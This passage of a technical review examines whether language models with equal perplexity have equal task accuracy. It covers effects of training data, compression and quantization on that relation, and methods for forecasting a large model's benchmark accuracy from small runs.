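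This is compatible with the flat mathematics scores Marín found in the same OPT family. If accuracy stays at 20% whatever the perplexity, two models with equal perplexity still have equal accuracy. The overlap means that size adds little information about accuracy once perplexity is known, not that lower perplexity always helps.

On six tasks where the scores of fully trained models jump with model size, accuracy rose steeply once perplexity fell below 8. For the two largest models, the perplexities of correct and incorrect options also began to separate at about that point. On twelve other tasks, where accuracy rose gradually, the two perplexities fell together for most of training and separated only near the end.

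Xia and colleagues also looked for text on which models with equal perplexity disagree. They generated some by subtracting the 30-billion-parameter model's probabilities from the 125-million-parameter model's, which favors words that only the small model rates as likely. The results were grammatical but odd. For example, one opening said that, fortunately, the day wasn't all, and the procedure continued it with "that great", although something bad should follow. Models of every size first got better at predicting such text, but the larger ones later got worse. Models with the same validation perplexity had clearly different perplexities on this text, so they hadn't learned exactly the same thing.

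The evidence on accuracy comes from an average over 74 multiple-choice tasks. Scores on single tasks fluctuated a lot during training but still roughly followed perplexity. Small models never reached the lowest perplexities, so only the larger ones could be compared at those levels.

### The perplexity-capability correspondence

In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) generalize this pattern into a claim they call the perplexity-capability correspondence. Models trained on the same data should have about the same abilities when they reach the same perplexity, whatever their size, architecture or training settings. Under this claim, the data determines a curve relating loss to accuracy for each task, and the other choices only determine how much compute it takes to reach a given point on that curve. The curve can be irregular, and accuracy need not always rise as loss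 falls.

If loss corresponds to accuracy, researchers can compare designs by the loss of small models, which would make research much cheaper. By one estimate, one training run with a billion parameters costs as much as 64 runs with 134 million or 65,536 runs with 4 million. Such small models get few exam questions right, so it is hard to tell from their accuracy which of two designs is better.

Lourie and colleagues trained models with 4 to 268 million parameters on FineWeb-Edu, a set of web pages selected for their educational content. They chose the learning rate, batch size and several other settings at random, and in one set of runs they also varied the number of layers and attention heads. On each of six multiple-choice benchmarks, accuracy plotted against loss followed a single curve, with some scatter. They also compared two versions of the Transformer that differ in where they place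 normalization layers, which keep the network's internal values in a steady range. Both versions followed a common trend.

These tests are less demanding than they look, because one of the six benchmarks is MMLU. Even Pythia-1B, almost four times the size of the largest model here, did little better than chance on MMLU when answering by letter. Models that guess have about the same accuracy whatever their perplexity, so only tasks on which small models beat chance, such as ARC-Easy, can test the claim. Lourie and colleagues treat the correspondence as a working assumption and recommend checking it in each new study, because testing a model takes far less compute than training it. They also say that the correspondence fails when the training data changes.

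### Equal loss from different training text

The best evidence on what breaks it comes from Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*. They described the relation between a model's loss on general text and its loss on a task with this formula:

task loss ≈ K × (text loss − E₁)^κ + E₂

E₁ and E₂ are the lowest losses that models trained on a given corpus could reach on the general text and on the task, and K and κ are fitted constants. The researchers trained models from scratch, changed one ingredient at a time, and checked whether the new models stayed on the old curve. They analyzed more than 6,000 saved copies of models, including published ones.

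Changing the training text moved the curve a lot. The tokenizer and architecture had only a small effect, even when Llama, a Transformer, was replaced with Mamba, which has no attention and processes text through a running internal state. Model size, context length, and optimizer settings made almost no difference.

Their results for three Llama models with 417 million parameters show how much the training text matters. Each model was trained on about 8 billion tokens from a different collection: FineWeb-Edu, the general web collection C4, or the Pile without its copyrighted parts. Text loss is the average over five collections, and task loss is the loss on the correct answers.

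| Training text | Text loss | ARC-Easy | ARC Challenge | HellaSwag | MMLU | PIQA | Average task loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 3.58 | 5.73 | 5.26 | 3.02 | 2.24 | 3.96 | 4.04 |
| C4 | 3.58 | 6.25 | 5.63 | 2.95 | 5.33 | 3.76 | 4.78 |
| The Pile | 3.41 | 5.96 | 5.55 | 3.26 | 4.46 | 4.18 | 4.68 |

The models trained on FineWeb-Edu and C4 have the same text loss, but their average task losses differ by 0.74. The FineWeb-Edu model does better on MMLU and the two sets of school science questions, while the C4 model does better on HellaSwag and PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physical tasks. The model trained on the Pile predicts general text best but has a higher average task loss than the FineWeb-Edu model.

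More than four-fifths of the gap between the FineWeb-Edu and C4 models comes from MMLU, and this part is hard to interpret. If the answers were single letters, as in the usual version of that test, both models had a higher loss than an even guess among the four letters would give (1.39). As with OPT, the FineWeb-Edu model's lower loss may only mean that it had learned to predict a letter, perhaps from quizzes on educational websites.

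Architecture also has some effect in these results. A Mamba model of about the same size, also trained on FineWeb-Edu, had the same loss as the Llama model on held-out FineWeb-Edu text (2.90). Its loss on ARC-Easy was 5.27, and Llama's was 5.73. When the models were trained on either of the other two collections, Llama did slightly better on ARC-Easy.

Lourie and colleagues cite this work in support of their correspondence, but it measured task loss, not accuracy. A correct answer can become more probable while a wrong one overtakes it, as in the "iron" and "magma" example. Mayilvahanan and colleagues note that the formula fitted Mamba's loss on ARC Challenge well even though Mamba never beat chance there. Their finding that training text changes the relation is strong evidence against comparing models by corpus perplexity alone. They also found that size and architecture change the relation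 little, but this is only indirect evidence that models with equal perplexity will answer equally well.

### Equal loss from the same training text

Models trained on the same text can still perform differently after further training for a particular task. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) generated artificial text from known rules so they could calculate the lowest possible loss and train models until they almost reached it. Most of the models were Transformers that, like Google's BERT, predict a hidden word from the words on both sides.

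To test what the models had learned, the researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on each model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. The probe was trained to identify a hidden grammatical category in the sentence. Training the probe does not change the model.

| Model | Loss | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
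| Training designed to hurt later tasks | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Lookup table | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The normal and sabotaged models have the same 235-million-parameter architecture and almost the same loss, but their scores differ by about seven points on each task. The lookup table, a hypothetical model whose activations are just the correct probabilities, has the best possible loss and the worst scores. Models with more than 9 million parameters had almost equal losses on this text, but probe accuracy rose from 40.4% to 50.5% as they grew. Accuracy also kept rising with further training after the loss had stopped falling.

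Liu and colleagues explain these differences by flatness. Many settings of a network's parameters give the same minimal loss, but small changes to the parameters raise the loss much less at a flat setting than at a sharp one. They measure flatness by the trace of the Hessian, which adds up the curvature of the loss along every parameter, so a lower trace means a flatter setting. The trace was 8.0 for the normally trained model and 19.3 for the sabotaged one.

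Ordinary training tends to find flat settings because it adjusts the parameters after each small batch of text, and the batches vary randomly. This randomness persists in language modeling because the missing word is uncertain even for a perfect model, whereas in many other problems it disappears once a model fits its data perfectly. The researchers prove that for SGD, the basic training algorithm, these random adjustments slowly move a model toward flatter settings without raising its loss. The proof assumes very small steps and a smooth, connected set of best settings. Large networks can imitate small ones, so their flattest available setting should be at least as flat as a small network's.

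It is less clear why flatness should help with later tasks. Liu and colleagues prove that flatness helps, but only for a one-layer network and a toy language of matched brackets. The network can work out a hidden bracket by counting left and right brackets, or it can fit the answers with many random features that partly cancel out. Counting gives the flatter solution and also works on a new task, measuring how unbalanced an arbitrary string of brackets is.

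The results provide little evidence about models that answer from a prompt without further training. Log loss is strictly proper, so two models with the lowest possible loss must have the same output probabilities on text like their training text. They would give the same answers on such text, and differences in their activations would show up only with a probe or further training. That may be why OPT models with equal perplexity performed alike when prompted. But real language models have losses well above the minimum, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, so two of them can have the same average loss while assigning different probabilities to every word.

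### When compression changes the ranking

Compression starts from a finished model, so training text can't explain why a compressed copy's accuracy differs from what its perplexity suggests. Xu compressed models by replacing large tables of parameters with products of smaller ones. How closely perplexity tracked accuracy varied by benchmark, with correlations of 0.77 on HellaSwag, 0.75 on PIQA, 0.68 on ARC-Easy, 0.62 on ARC Challenge, 0.45 on the pronoun puzzles of WinoGrande and 0.20 on BoolQ. A straight line could therefore account for 59% of the variation in accuracy on HellaSwag but only 4% on BoolQ.

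Compression can change the probabilities of the answer options without changing their ranking, but Xu argues that how often perplexity and accuracy diverge depends on the benchmark. The two should be more closely related when each option is a whole phrase, because the option's score then adds up the log-probabilities of many tokens, as perplexity does. The relationship is weakest for BoolQ, which compares single tokens. WinoGrande excludes questions that a program could answer from word patterns alone, so a more fluent sentence is no more likely to be correct.

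That account is plausible, but six benchmarks are too few to confirm it. BoolQ is the only one with single-token answers, but it is also the only reading test. HellaSwag's wrong endings were filtered to fool language models, yet it has the highest correlation of the six.

### Answers that flip

Compression can change a model's answers even when it leaves perplexity and accuracy unchanged. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, studied quantization, which stores a model's parameters with fewer bits. They counted flips, which are answers that went from right to wrong or wrong to right. On seven benchmarks, including LAMBADA, six quantization methods changed accuracy by at most 2%, but up to 13.6% of the answers flipped. Only the mildest method, which kept the parameters at 8 bits and the other calculations at 16, caused few flips.

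Gains and losses nearly cancel, even though a wrong answer on a four-option test can become right in only one way. Dutta and colleagues attribute this to the margin in probability between the model's top two options. For the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 on MMLU, the average margin was 0.76 for right answers and 0.43 for wrong ones, so wrong answers change more easily. Under one 4-bit method, 5.0% of this model's right answers changed, compared with 13.2% of its wrong ones.

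Suppose the original model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right. At those rates, 30 right answers become wrong and 53 wrong answers change. If between a third and a half of those 53 change to the correct option, 18 to 26 answers become right. Accuracy then falls by only 0.4 to 1.2 points, although about 50 answers have switched between right and wrong.

Perplexity can hide changes in the same way. If compression raises one correct token's probability from 0.2 to 0.4 and lowers another's from 0.2 to 0.1, perplexity over the two tokens stays at 5. Dutta and colleagues plotted the change for each token of a Wikipedia text and found that the changes looked like symmetric noise, which mostly cancels in the average. They are unsure how exact the analogy is.

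Flips don't lower benchmark accuracy if as many answers improve as get worse, but they matter to someone who expects the compressed model to behave like the original. In a test of longer conversations judged by GPT-4, models with more flips also tended to score worse, so some loss of quality had not shown up in benchmark accuracy. *Prune, Don't Merge* (2026) reports that many answers also changed in compressed mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their sub-networks, even though the net changes were small.

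Comparing the two models' probabilities directly shows such changes better than either score. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, examined 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 open models. She calculated the total variation for each token, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' probabilities. If only two probabilities change, "tea" from 0.50 to 0.42 and "coffee" from 0.30 to 0.38, the total variation is 0.08. The share of tokens whose top prediction changed was close to the average total variation, with a median ratio of 1.05. An average of 0.08 would therefore mean that about 8% of top predictions had changed.

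The more common measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is harder to interpret. For small changes, the number of altered predictions grows roughly with the square root of the divergence, so quadrupling the divergence about doubles the number of altered predictions. The exact conversion varied fourfold between models and texts. These measures assess fidelity to the original model, and Felicio cautions that fidelity and task accuracy can diverge.

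### What the models need to share

The most important condition for inferring equal ability from equal perplexity is that the models were trained on exactly the same corpus. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that even removing duplicate documents from the Pile moved models onto a slightly different curve. The models also need to be compared on the same validation text, and the choice of text can change a forecast of accuracy as well as the comparison. The FineWeb-Edu and C4 models above had equal average loss across five collections, but on held-out FineWeb-Edu text alone their losses were 2.90 and 3.29.

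Models with equal perplexity can be expected to have equal accuracy only if their training method is also conventional. Some published models departed from the curve for their training text, possibly because they used the same parameters to read tokens and to predict them. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also cite work in which gradually adding layers during training changed the relationship between perplexity and accuracy. Compression and reinforcement learning alter a model after pretraining, so equal perplexity is then weaker evidence of equal accuracy.

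The relationship between target-word perplexity and accuracy depends less on the training corpus, at least on LAMBADA, where GPT-2, GPT-Neo and GPT-3 followed nearly the same curve despite training on different text. Training text that helps a model predict the missing words improves both measures, but it may not improve corpus perplexity. Architecture can still matter, since the Universal Transformer was far more accurate than the GPT-2 trend would predict for a model with its perplexity.

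## Forecasting task accuracy from loss and compute

Models trained on the same text tend to have similar accuracy when their loss is equal. A developer can therefore measure loss and accuracy in small models, fit a curve, and use it to estimate a much larger model's accuracy before training it. The best forecasts are within one or two percentage points of the actual score. Others miss by ten or more, and on many tasks accuracy does not follow a smooth curve that can be extended to larger models.

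### Why loss forecasts are not enough

A large training run can cost millions of dollars, and developers have to choose the architecture, the training text and most of the settings before it starts. They usually compare the options by task scores, not perplexity. Early scores also help safety evaluators, who can prepare tests and safeguards before a model is finished if they expect it to become good at something like finding security flaws in software.

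Loss is fairly easy to forecast. In *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024), Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues predicted the loss of two models to within 0.7%, using small runs that together took a fraction of the compute. But a developer can't tell from predicted loss alone how many exam questions a model will get right, because that also depends on the task, the training text and, as Schaeffer and colleagues found, how much probability the model gives to wrong options.

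Loss on general text does not reliably rank finished models by accuracy either. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 reasoning models on six hard tests of mathematics, science, programming and general knowledge. The rank correlation between a model's loss on web text and its accuracy averaged only 0.36. The models came from six families and had received different kinds of training after pretraining, which made them harder to rank than models from one family.

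### The two-step method

The usual solution is to forecast a loss first and then convert it into accuracy. The first step fits a scaling law to small runs, where C is the compute used for training:

loss = E + λ/C^η

E is the irreducible loss, and λ and η are fitted constants. Forecasters can measure the loss on general text or only on the correct answers to the task. If the runs differ in training tokens per parameter, the formula with separate terms for parameters and tokens works better.

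The second step fits an S-shaped curve to the losses and accuracies of the same small models:

accuracy = b + a/(1 + e^(k × (loss − L₀)))

The floor, b, is the score from guessing, and the ceiling is a + b. L₀ is the loss at which accuracy is halfway between them, and k sets how steep the curve is there.

Suppose the first step gives E = 0.5, λ = 1 and η = 0.15, with C measured in multiples of the largest small run. That run has a loss of 1.5, and a run with 100 times as much compute should have a loss of 0.5 + 1/100^0.15, or 1.00. If the second curve has a floor of 25%, a ceiling of 95%, k = 8 and L₀ = 1.0, the forecast accuracy is 60%.

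Now suppose that the true value of η is 0.13. The large model's loss will be 1.05 instead of 1.00, and its accuracy will be 53%. An error of 5% in the loss has become an error of 7 points in accuracy. The same relative error does much less damage near the floor or the ceiling:

| Predicted loss | Predicted accuracy | Accuracy if the loss is 5% higher |
|---|---|---|
| 1.50 | 26.3% | 25.7% |
| 1.00 | 60.0% | 53.1% |
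| 0.60 | 92.3% | 91.6% |

The second step can also go wrong on its own. All the small models in this example score close to 25%, and many curves fit these scores about equally well. One with k = 6 and L₀ = 0.83 differs from the original by less than 0.2 percentage points at every loss above 1.5, but at a loss of 1.00 it predicts 44% accuracy instead of 60%. The forecaster needs at least one model that scores clearly above 25% to choose between the two curves.

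### Averages and single tasks

Gadre and colleagues trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three collections of web text: C4, RedPajama and RefinedWeb. They measured loss on held-out text from C4 and related it to the error rate, averaged over 17 tasks that included LAMBADA:

error rate = ε − m × e^(−γ × loss) = ε − m/perplexity^γ

ε, m and γ are fitted constants. If ε and m are both 1 and γ is the number of tokens in the answer, the equation becomes the exact-match formula from the dispute over emergent abilities.

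The table gives the relative errors of the forecasts for three models with 6.9 billion parameters, which took about 20 times as much compute to train as the small runs used for each forecast.

| Training text | Average of 17 tasks | LAMBADA | ARC-Easy | OpenBookQA | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 0.14% | 15.0% | 29.0% | 16.8% | 79.6% |
| RedPajama | 0.05% | 14.4% | 5.2% | 8.4% | 25.7% |
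| RefinedWeb | 2.94% | 16.6% | 26.1% | 1.9% | 82.0% |

These are percentages of the error rate, not percentage points. If a model gets 40% of the LAMBADA passages wrong, a relative error of 15% means the forecast was 34% or 46%.

The average is much easier to forecast than any one task, probably because irregularities in different tasks partly cancel. Forecasting the average helps in comparing two training recipes, but not in predicting one particular ability. The 0.05% error is also partly luck. For a smaller model trained on far more text than usual, the error was 3.6%. When Gadre and colleagues left out the largest of the small models, which has 1.4 billion parameters, the error rose from 0.05% to 10.64%. The second step needed that model, although the first did not, and fitting the second step took about ten times as much computing time.

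### Llama 3 and the model ladder

For Llama 3 in 2024, Meta's developers used compute to predict a different loss, the loss on a benchmark's correct answers, and then converted it to accuracy with an S-shaped curve. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia, Liu and colleagues, 2024) notes that this forecast covered only one benchmark, ARC Challenge, and required a search for the best model size at each level of compute. The paper estimates that earlier forecasts, including Meta's, used 5% or more of the target model's compute.

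Bhagia and colleagues wanted to forecast accuracy on individual tasks using less compute. They trained a "ladder" of 16 models, with four sizes from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters and four amounts of text for each size. They used the ladder to forecast the accuracy of two OLMo 2 models, one with 7 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens and one with 13 billion parameters trained on 5 trillion. Training the ladder took about 1% as much compute as training the two larger models together.

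On average, the forecasts missed by 3.8 points for the smaller target and 4.2 for the larger. On MMLU, HellaSwag, PIQA and Social IQa, a test of reasoning about social situations, they were within 2 points for both. The next table separates the errors of the two steps for the 7-billion-parameter model. The middle column shows the second step's error when it used the model's true loss. All errors in the table are relative.

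| Task | Error in the loss | Error in accuracy, given the true loss | Error of the whole forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge | 7.0% | 7.6% | 16.9% |
| OpenBookQA | 1.3% | 8.2% | 10.6% |
| ARC-Easy | 13.3% | 4.5% | 9.4% |
| CommonsenseQA | 11.7% | 1.0% | 4.2% |
| Social IQa | 4.3% | 4.7% | 2.0% |
| HellaSwag | 0.3% | 1.1% | 1.4% |
| MMLU | 1.3% | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| PIQA | 2.0% | 2.3% | 1.0% |

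On ARC Challenge, the errors from the two steps add up. On Social IQa they mostly cancel, so the final forecast is better than either step alone, but nobody could have known in advance that they would. On CommonsenseQA, a large error in the predicted loss has little effect on the predicted accuracy, as in the flatter parts of the invented curve.

Schaeffer and colleagues' results suggest that a loss that also accounts for wrong answers should forecast better. When Bhagia and colleagues tried one, the forecast error on MMLU rose from 1.3% to 18.3%. Loss on general text from C4 did better on some tasks, cutting the error on ARC Challenge from 16.9% to 1.4%. But the researchers could only tell which loss worked best after training the target models, and a forecaster would have to choose one beforehand.

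Large fluctuations in a task's scores between checkpoints are an early warning that its accuracy may be hard to predict. Across ten tasks, the more the loss fluctuated at the end of training in the largest ladder model, the larger the error in predicting accuracy tended to be (a correlation of 0.82). OpenBookQA is among the noisier tasks, partly because it has only 500 questions.

All these forecasts are for full-text scoring. Models as small as those in the ladder can't yet answer by letter, so their letter scores are almost useless for extrapolation. Because strong models can score much higher by letter than by full text, an accurate full-text forecast may predict their letter scores poorly.

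### Predicting accuracy directly from compute

If errors in the first step cause so much trouble, one could try leaving it out. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, propose a formula that goes straight from compute to accuracy, Q:

−ln Q = A/C^α

A and α are fitted separately for each benchmark. For multiple-choice tests, Q is accuracy rescaled so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 1. The formula has the form of a scaling law for loss without the irreducible term, because the researchers assume that a model with unlimited compute would get everything right. OpenAI had similarly predicted GPT-4's average log success rate on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, by extrapolating from models trained with a thousandth of the compute.

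Krajewski and colleagues at Apple ran 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters and 350 billion training tokens. Three-quarters of the training data was general web text, and the rest was code and mathematics. They fitted the formula to the smaller runs and tested it on runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. Across twelve benchmarks, the forecasts were off by an average of 2.0 points. The error was 0.5 points on SciQ, a set of science questions, 2.6 on LAMBADA, and 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems.

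A more flexible formula, with six constants instead of two, had a slightly larger average error of 2.5 points, but it was much more accurate on LAMBADA, with an error of only 0.4 points.

When the ratio of training tokens to parameters varies, the formula becomes:

−ln Q = A/N^α + B/D^β

For LAMBADA, the fitted constants are A = 11,418, α = 0.509, B = 91.0 and β = 0.235. In the 2020 dispute over Turing-NLG, the formula predicts that going from 8.3 to 17 billion parameters with 157 billion training tokens would raise accuracy by 2.3 points. Keeping the smaller model and doubling the text would raise it by 2.4. The actual gain from the larger model was 1.5 points. This comparison is rough because the formula overestimates both models' scores by six or seven points, presumably because the models were trained on older and different text. But the earlier estimate from Hoffmann and colleagues'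 loss formula also showed a slightly larger improvement from extra text than from extra size.

### Mislabelled and ambiguous items

No model can score 100% if some of the reference answers are wrong or several answers are equally good. Krajewski and colleagues therefore tried a version of the law with a ceiling:

−ln Q = A/C^α + E

The highest possible score is then e^(−E). The fitted ceiling stayed at 100% on seven of the twelve benchmarks. It was 94.7% for LAMBADA, 91.2% for HellaSwag and 90.3% for PIQA. Adding the ceiling reduced the forecast error on LAMBADA from 2.6 to 1.7 points. The fitted ceilings were lower for WinoGrande, at 77.6%, and for WebQS, a set of factual questions, at 51%. Krajewski and colleagues consider both unlikely to be right.

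The figure for LAMBADA isn't reliable either. The large models used to test the forecasts scored about 75%, so the 95% ceiling extrapolates almost 20 points beyond them. The six-constant formula, which forecast LAMBADA best, levels off at 77.9% with unlimited compute. Three formulas fitted to the same set of experiments put the ceiling at 78%, 95% and 100%. Checking the passages by hand would be a better way to find how many have more than one good answer.

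### The case against predictable scaling

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined Gadre and colleagues' models on all 46 tasks on which they had been tested, not just the 17 in the average. Only 18 tasks (39%) improved smoothly enough to predict. On these, a simple transformation of the loss made the curve roughly straight.

They sorted the other 28 into five classes:

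- Inverse: performance gets worse as loss improves.
- Nonmonotonic: performance changes direction, for example by rising and then falling.
- Noisy: performance improves, but the results are too scattered to extrapolate.
- Trendless: performance shows no clear direction.
- Breakthrough: performance stays low and then rises quickly, often along an S-shaped curve.

The text used to measure loss also mattered. On CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, models trained on RedPajama seemed better than models trained on C4 when both had the same loss on C4 text. When loss was measured on code in 100 programming languages, the C4 models seemed better. On HellaSwag, the two groups followed the same curve when loss was measured on C4, but the C4 models seemed far better when it was measured on code.

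This is probably because C4 is mostly ordinary English, so a model trained on it has to be quite strong to predict code as well as a weaker model that has seen more code. Matching the two by their loss on code therefore pairs a strong C4 model with a weaker RedPajama model. The choice of text used to measure loss changes which models are paired, but not the models' answers.

Even with the same training text and task, the curve can depend on details of the test. Lourie and colleagues compared Gadre's results with those of DataDecide, a project that trained small models on 25 collections of text. Accuracy on CommonsenseQA changed direction in Gadre's results but improved cleanly in DataDecide's, which used more answer options per question. BoolQ showed no visible trend in DataDecide because the models' losses were too close together, but a trend appeared over the wider range of losses in Gadre's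 results.

Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence comes from two existing projects, which might share biases they missed. They also limit their claim to current practice. They point out that training neural networks used to be unreliable too, and that better methods might make these forecasts reliable, as they did with training.

### Where the two sides disagree

Much of the apparent conflict comes from the choice of tasks. Gadre and colleagues averaged only tasks on which at least one model with 154 million parameters scored at least ten points above chance. Krajewski and colleagues excluded runs that scored less than five points above chance when they fitted their two-constant law. They warn that extrapolation is reliable only above a certain amount of compute, which differs by task. Lourie and colleagues counted every task. Models that score near chance produce flat or noisy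 curves, so the 39% describes these models and tasks, and the share might well differ for larger models.

The two sides also define "predictable" differently. Lourie and colleagues count S-shaped curves as irregular because they are hard to extrapolate from the flat part. The two-step method fits an S-shaped curve, and it can work if accuracy has already begun to rise in some of the small models.

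Studies disagree about whether to predict loss before predicting accuracy. When Bhagia and colleagues skipped that step and predicted accuracy from model size and training tokens, they missed by more than 30 points on average. In Krajewski and colleagues' comparison, however, a law that predicted accuracy directly missed by 1.5 points on average, while the two-step method with an S-shaped curve missed by 4.7.

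Bhagia and colleagues extrapolated to models that used about 80 and 200 times as much compute as the largest run in the ladder, while Krajewski and colleagues extrapolated by a factor of 6.7. The experiments also used different formulas and different sizes of small models. So the direct law has worked well in short extrapolations, but there is little evidence that it would beat the two-step method in long ones.

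The results on CommonsenseQA are harder to reconcile. The curve changed direction in one project and was smooth in another, and Bhagia and colleagues forecast the score to within 5%. The number of answer options may explain the difference, but nobody has varied it alone. For now, forecasters have to plot small models' results on the exact version of the test that will be used for the large model.

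### Tests from 2026

*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) provides evidence that loss can predict accuracy. It plots accuracy against loss per byte for models with 14 to 600 million parameters, some trained on the same text several times and others on paraphrases of it. On each task tested, all the models fell on one monotonic curve. At least at these sizes, a developer who runs short of text could therefore use the same curve to forecast accuracy whether they repeat the text or paraphrase it.

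The first step of the two-step method, fitting a scaling law for loss, depends on how well the small models are tuned. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues tried to fit such a law to models with 4 to 34 million parameters, varying how many combinations of training settings they tried. They could see no law with 4 combinations per scale, a clear but imprecise one with 64, and an accurate one only with 256. Small models are very sensitive to their settings. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. If a developer tunes the small models badly, their losses will be too high by varying amounts, and the resulting error will carry over to the accuracy forecast in the second step.

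Patel and colleagues compared three kinds of forecast on a single training run of OLMo-3-7B. They used saved copies of the model from the first 80,000 steps to predict its accuracy on ten multiple-choice benchmarks at 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as many. Of these, forecasts from loss on web text missed by an average of 5.9 points, nearly the same as the 5.5 points for forecasts made directly from compute.

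Their own method's forecast was off by 2.4 points. It measures how well the model predicts each token of worked solutions written by an expert, who can be a person or a stronger model. One such measure is the share of tokens for which the expert's choice is among the model's top five predictions, with more weight on common tokens. This is a kind of accuracy, but it changes gradually because a solution contains hundreds of tokens and near misses count, so it can improve long before the model can solve the problem unaided.

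For each benchmark, Patel and colleagues picked, from 80 such measures, the one whose early values best predicted its own later values, without looking at the final accuracy. This method had the smallest error on five of the ten benchmarks. On HellaSwag it missed by 0.3 points, compared with 9.4 for loss, even though both had fitted the early results closely. But it missed by 4.9 points on ARC-Easy, where loss missed by 0.1, and by 6.9 on OpenBookQA, where compute was almost exactly right. Each benchmark had only one final score, from one model, so some of these near-perfect forecasts must be luck.

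Most of these methods produce a single number, which is hard to act on. A safety evaluator who is told that a model will score 60% on a dangerous task also needs to know whether 75% is plausible. Krajewski and colleagues list the lack of calibrated ranges among the limits of their work. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) proposes training a separate network to supply such a range. The network takes the probabilities that a model gives to individual validation tokens, along with the model's past task scores, and predicts a distribution of future accuracies. Unlike the usual S-shaped curve, this method does not assume that the average loss contains all the information needed for a forecast, or that every task follows the same shape.
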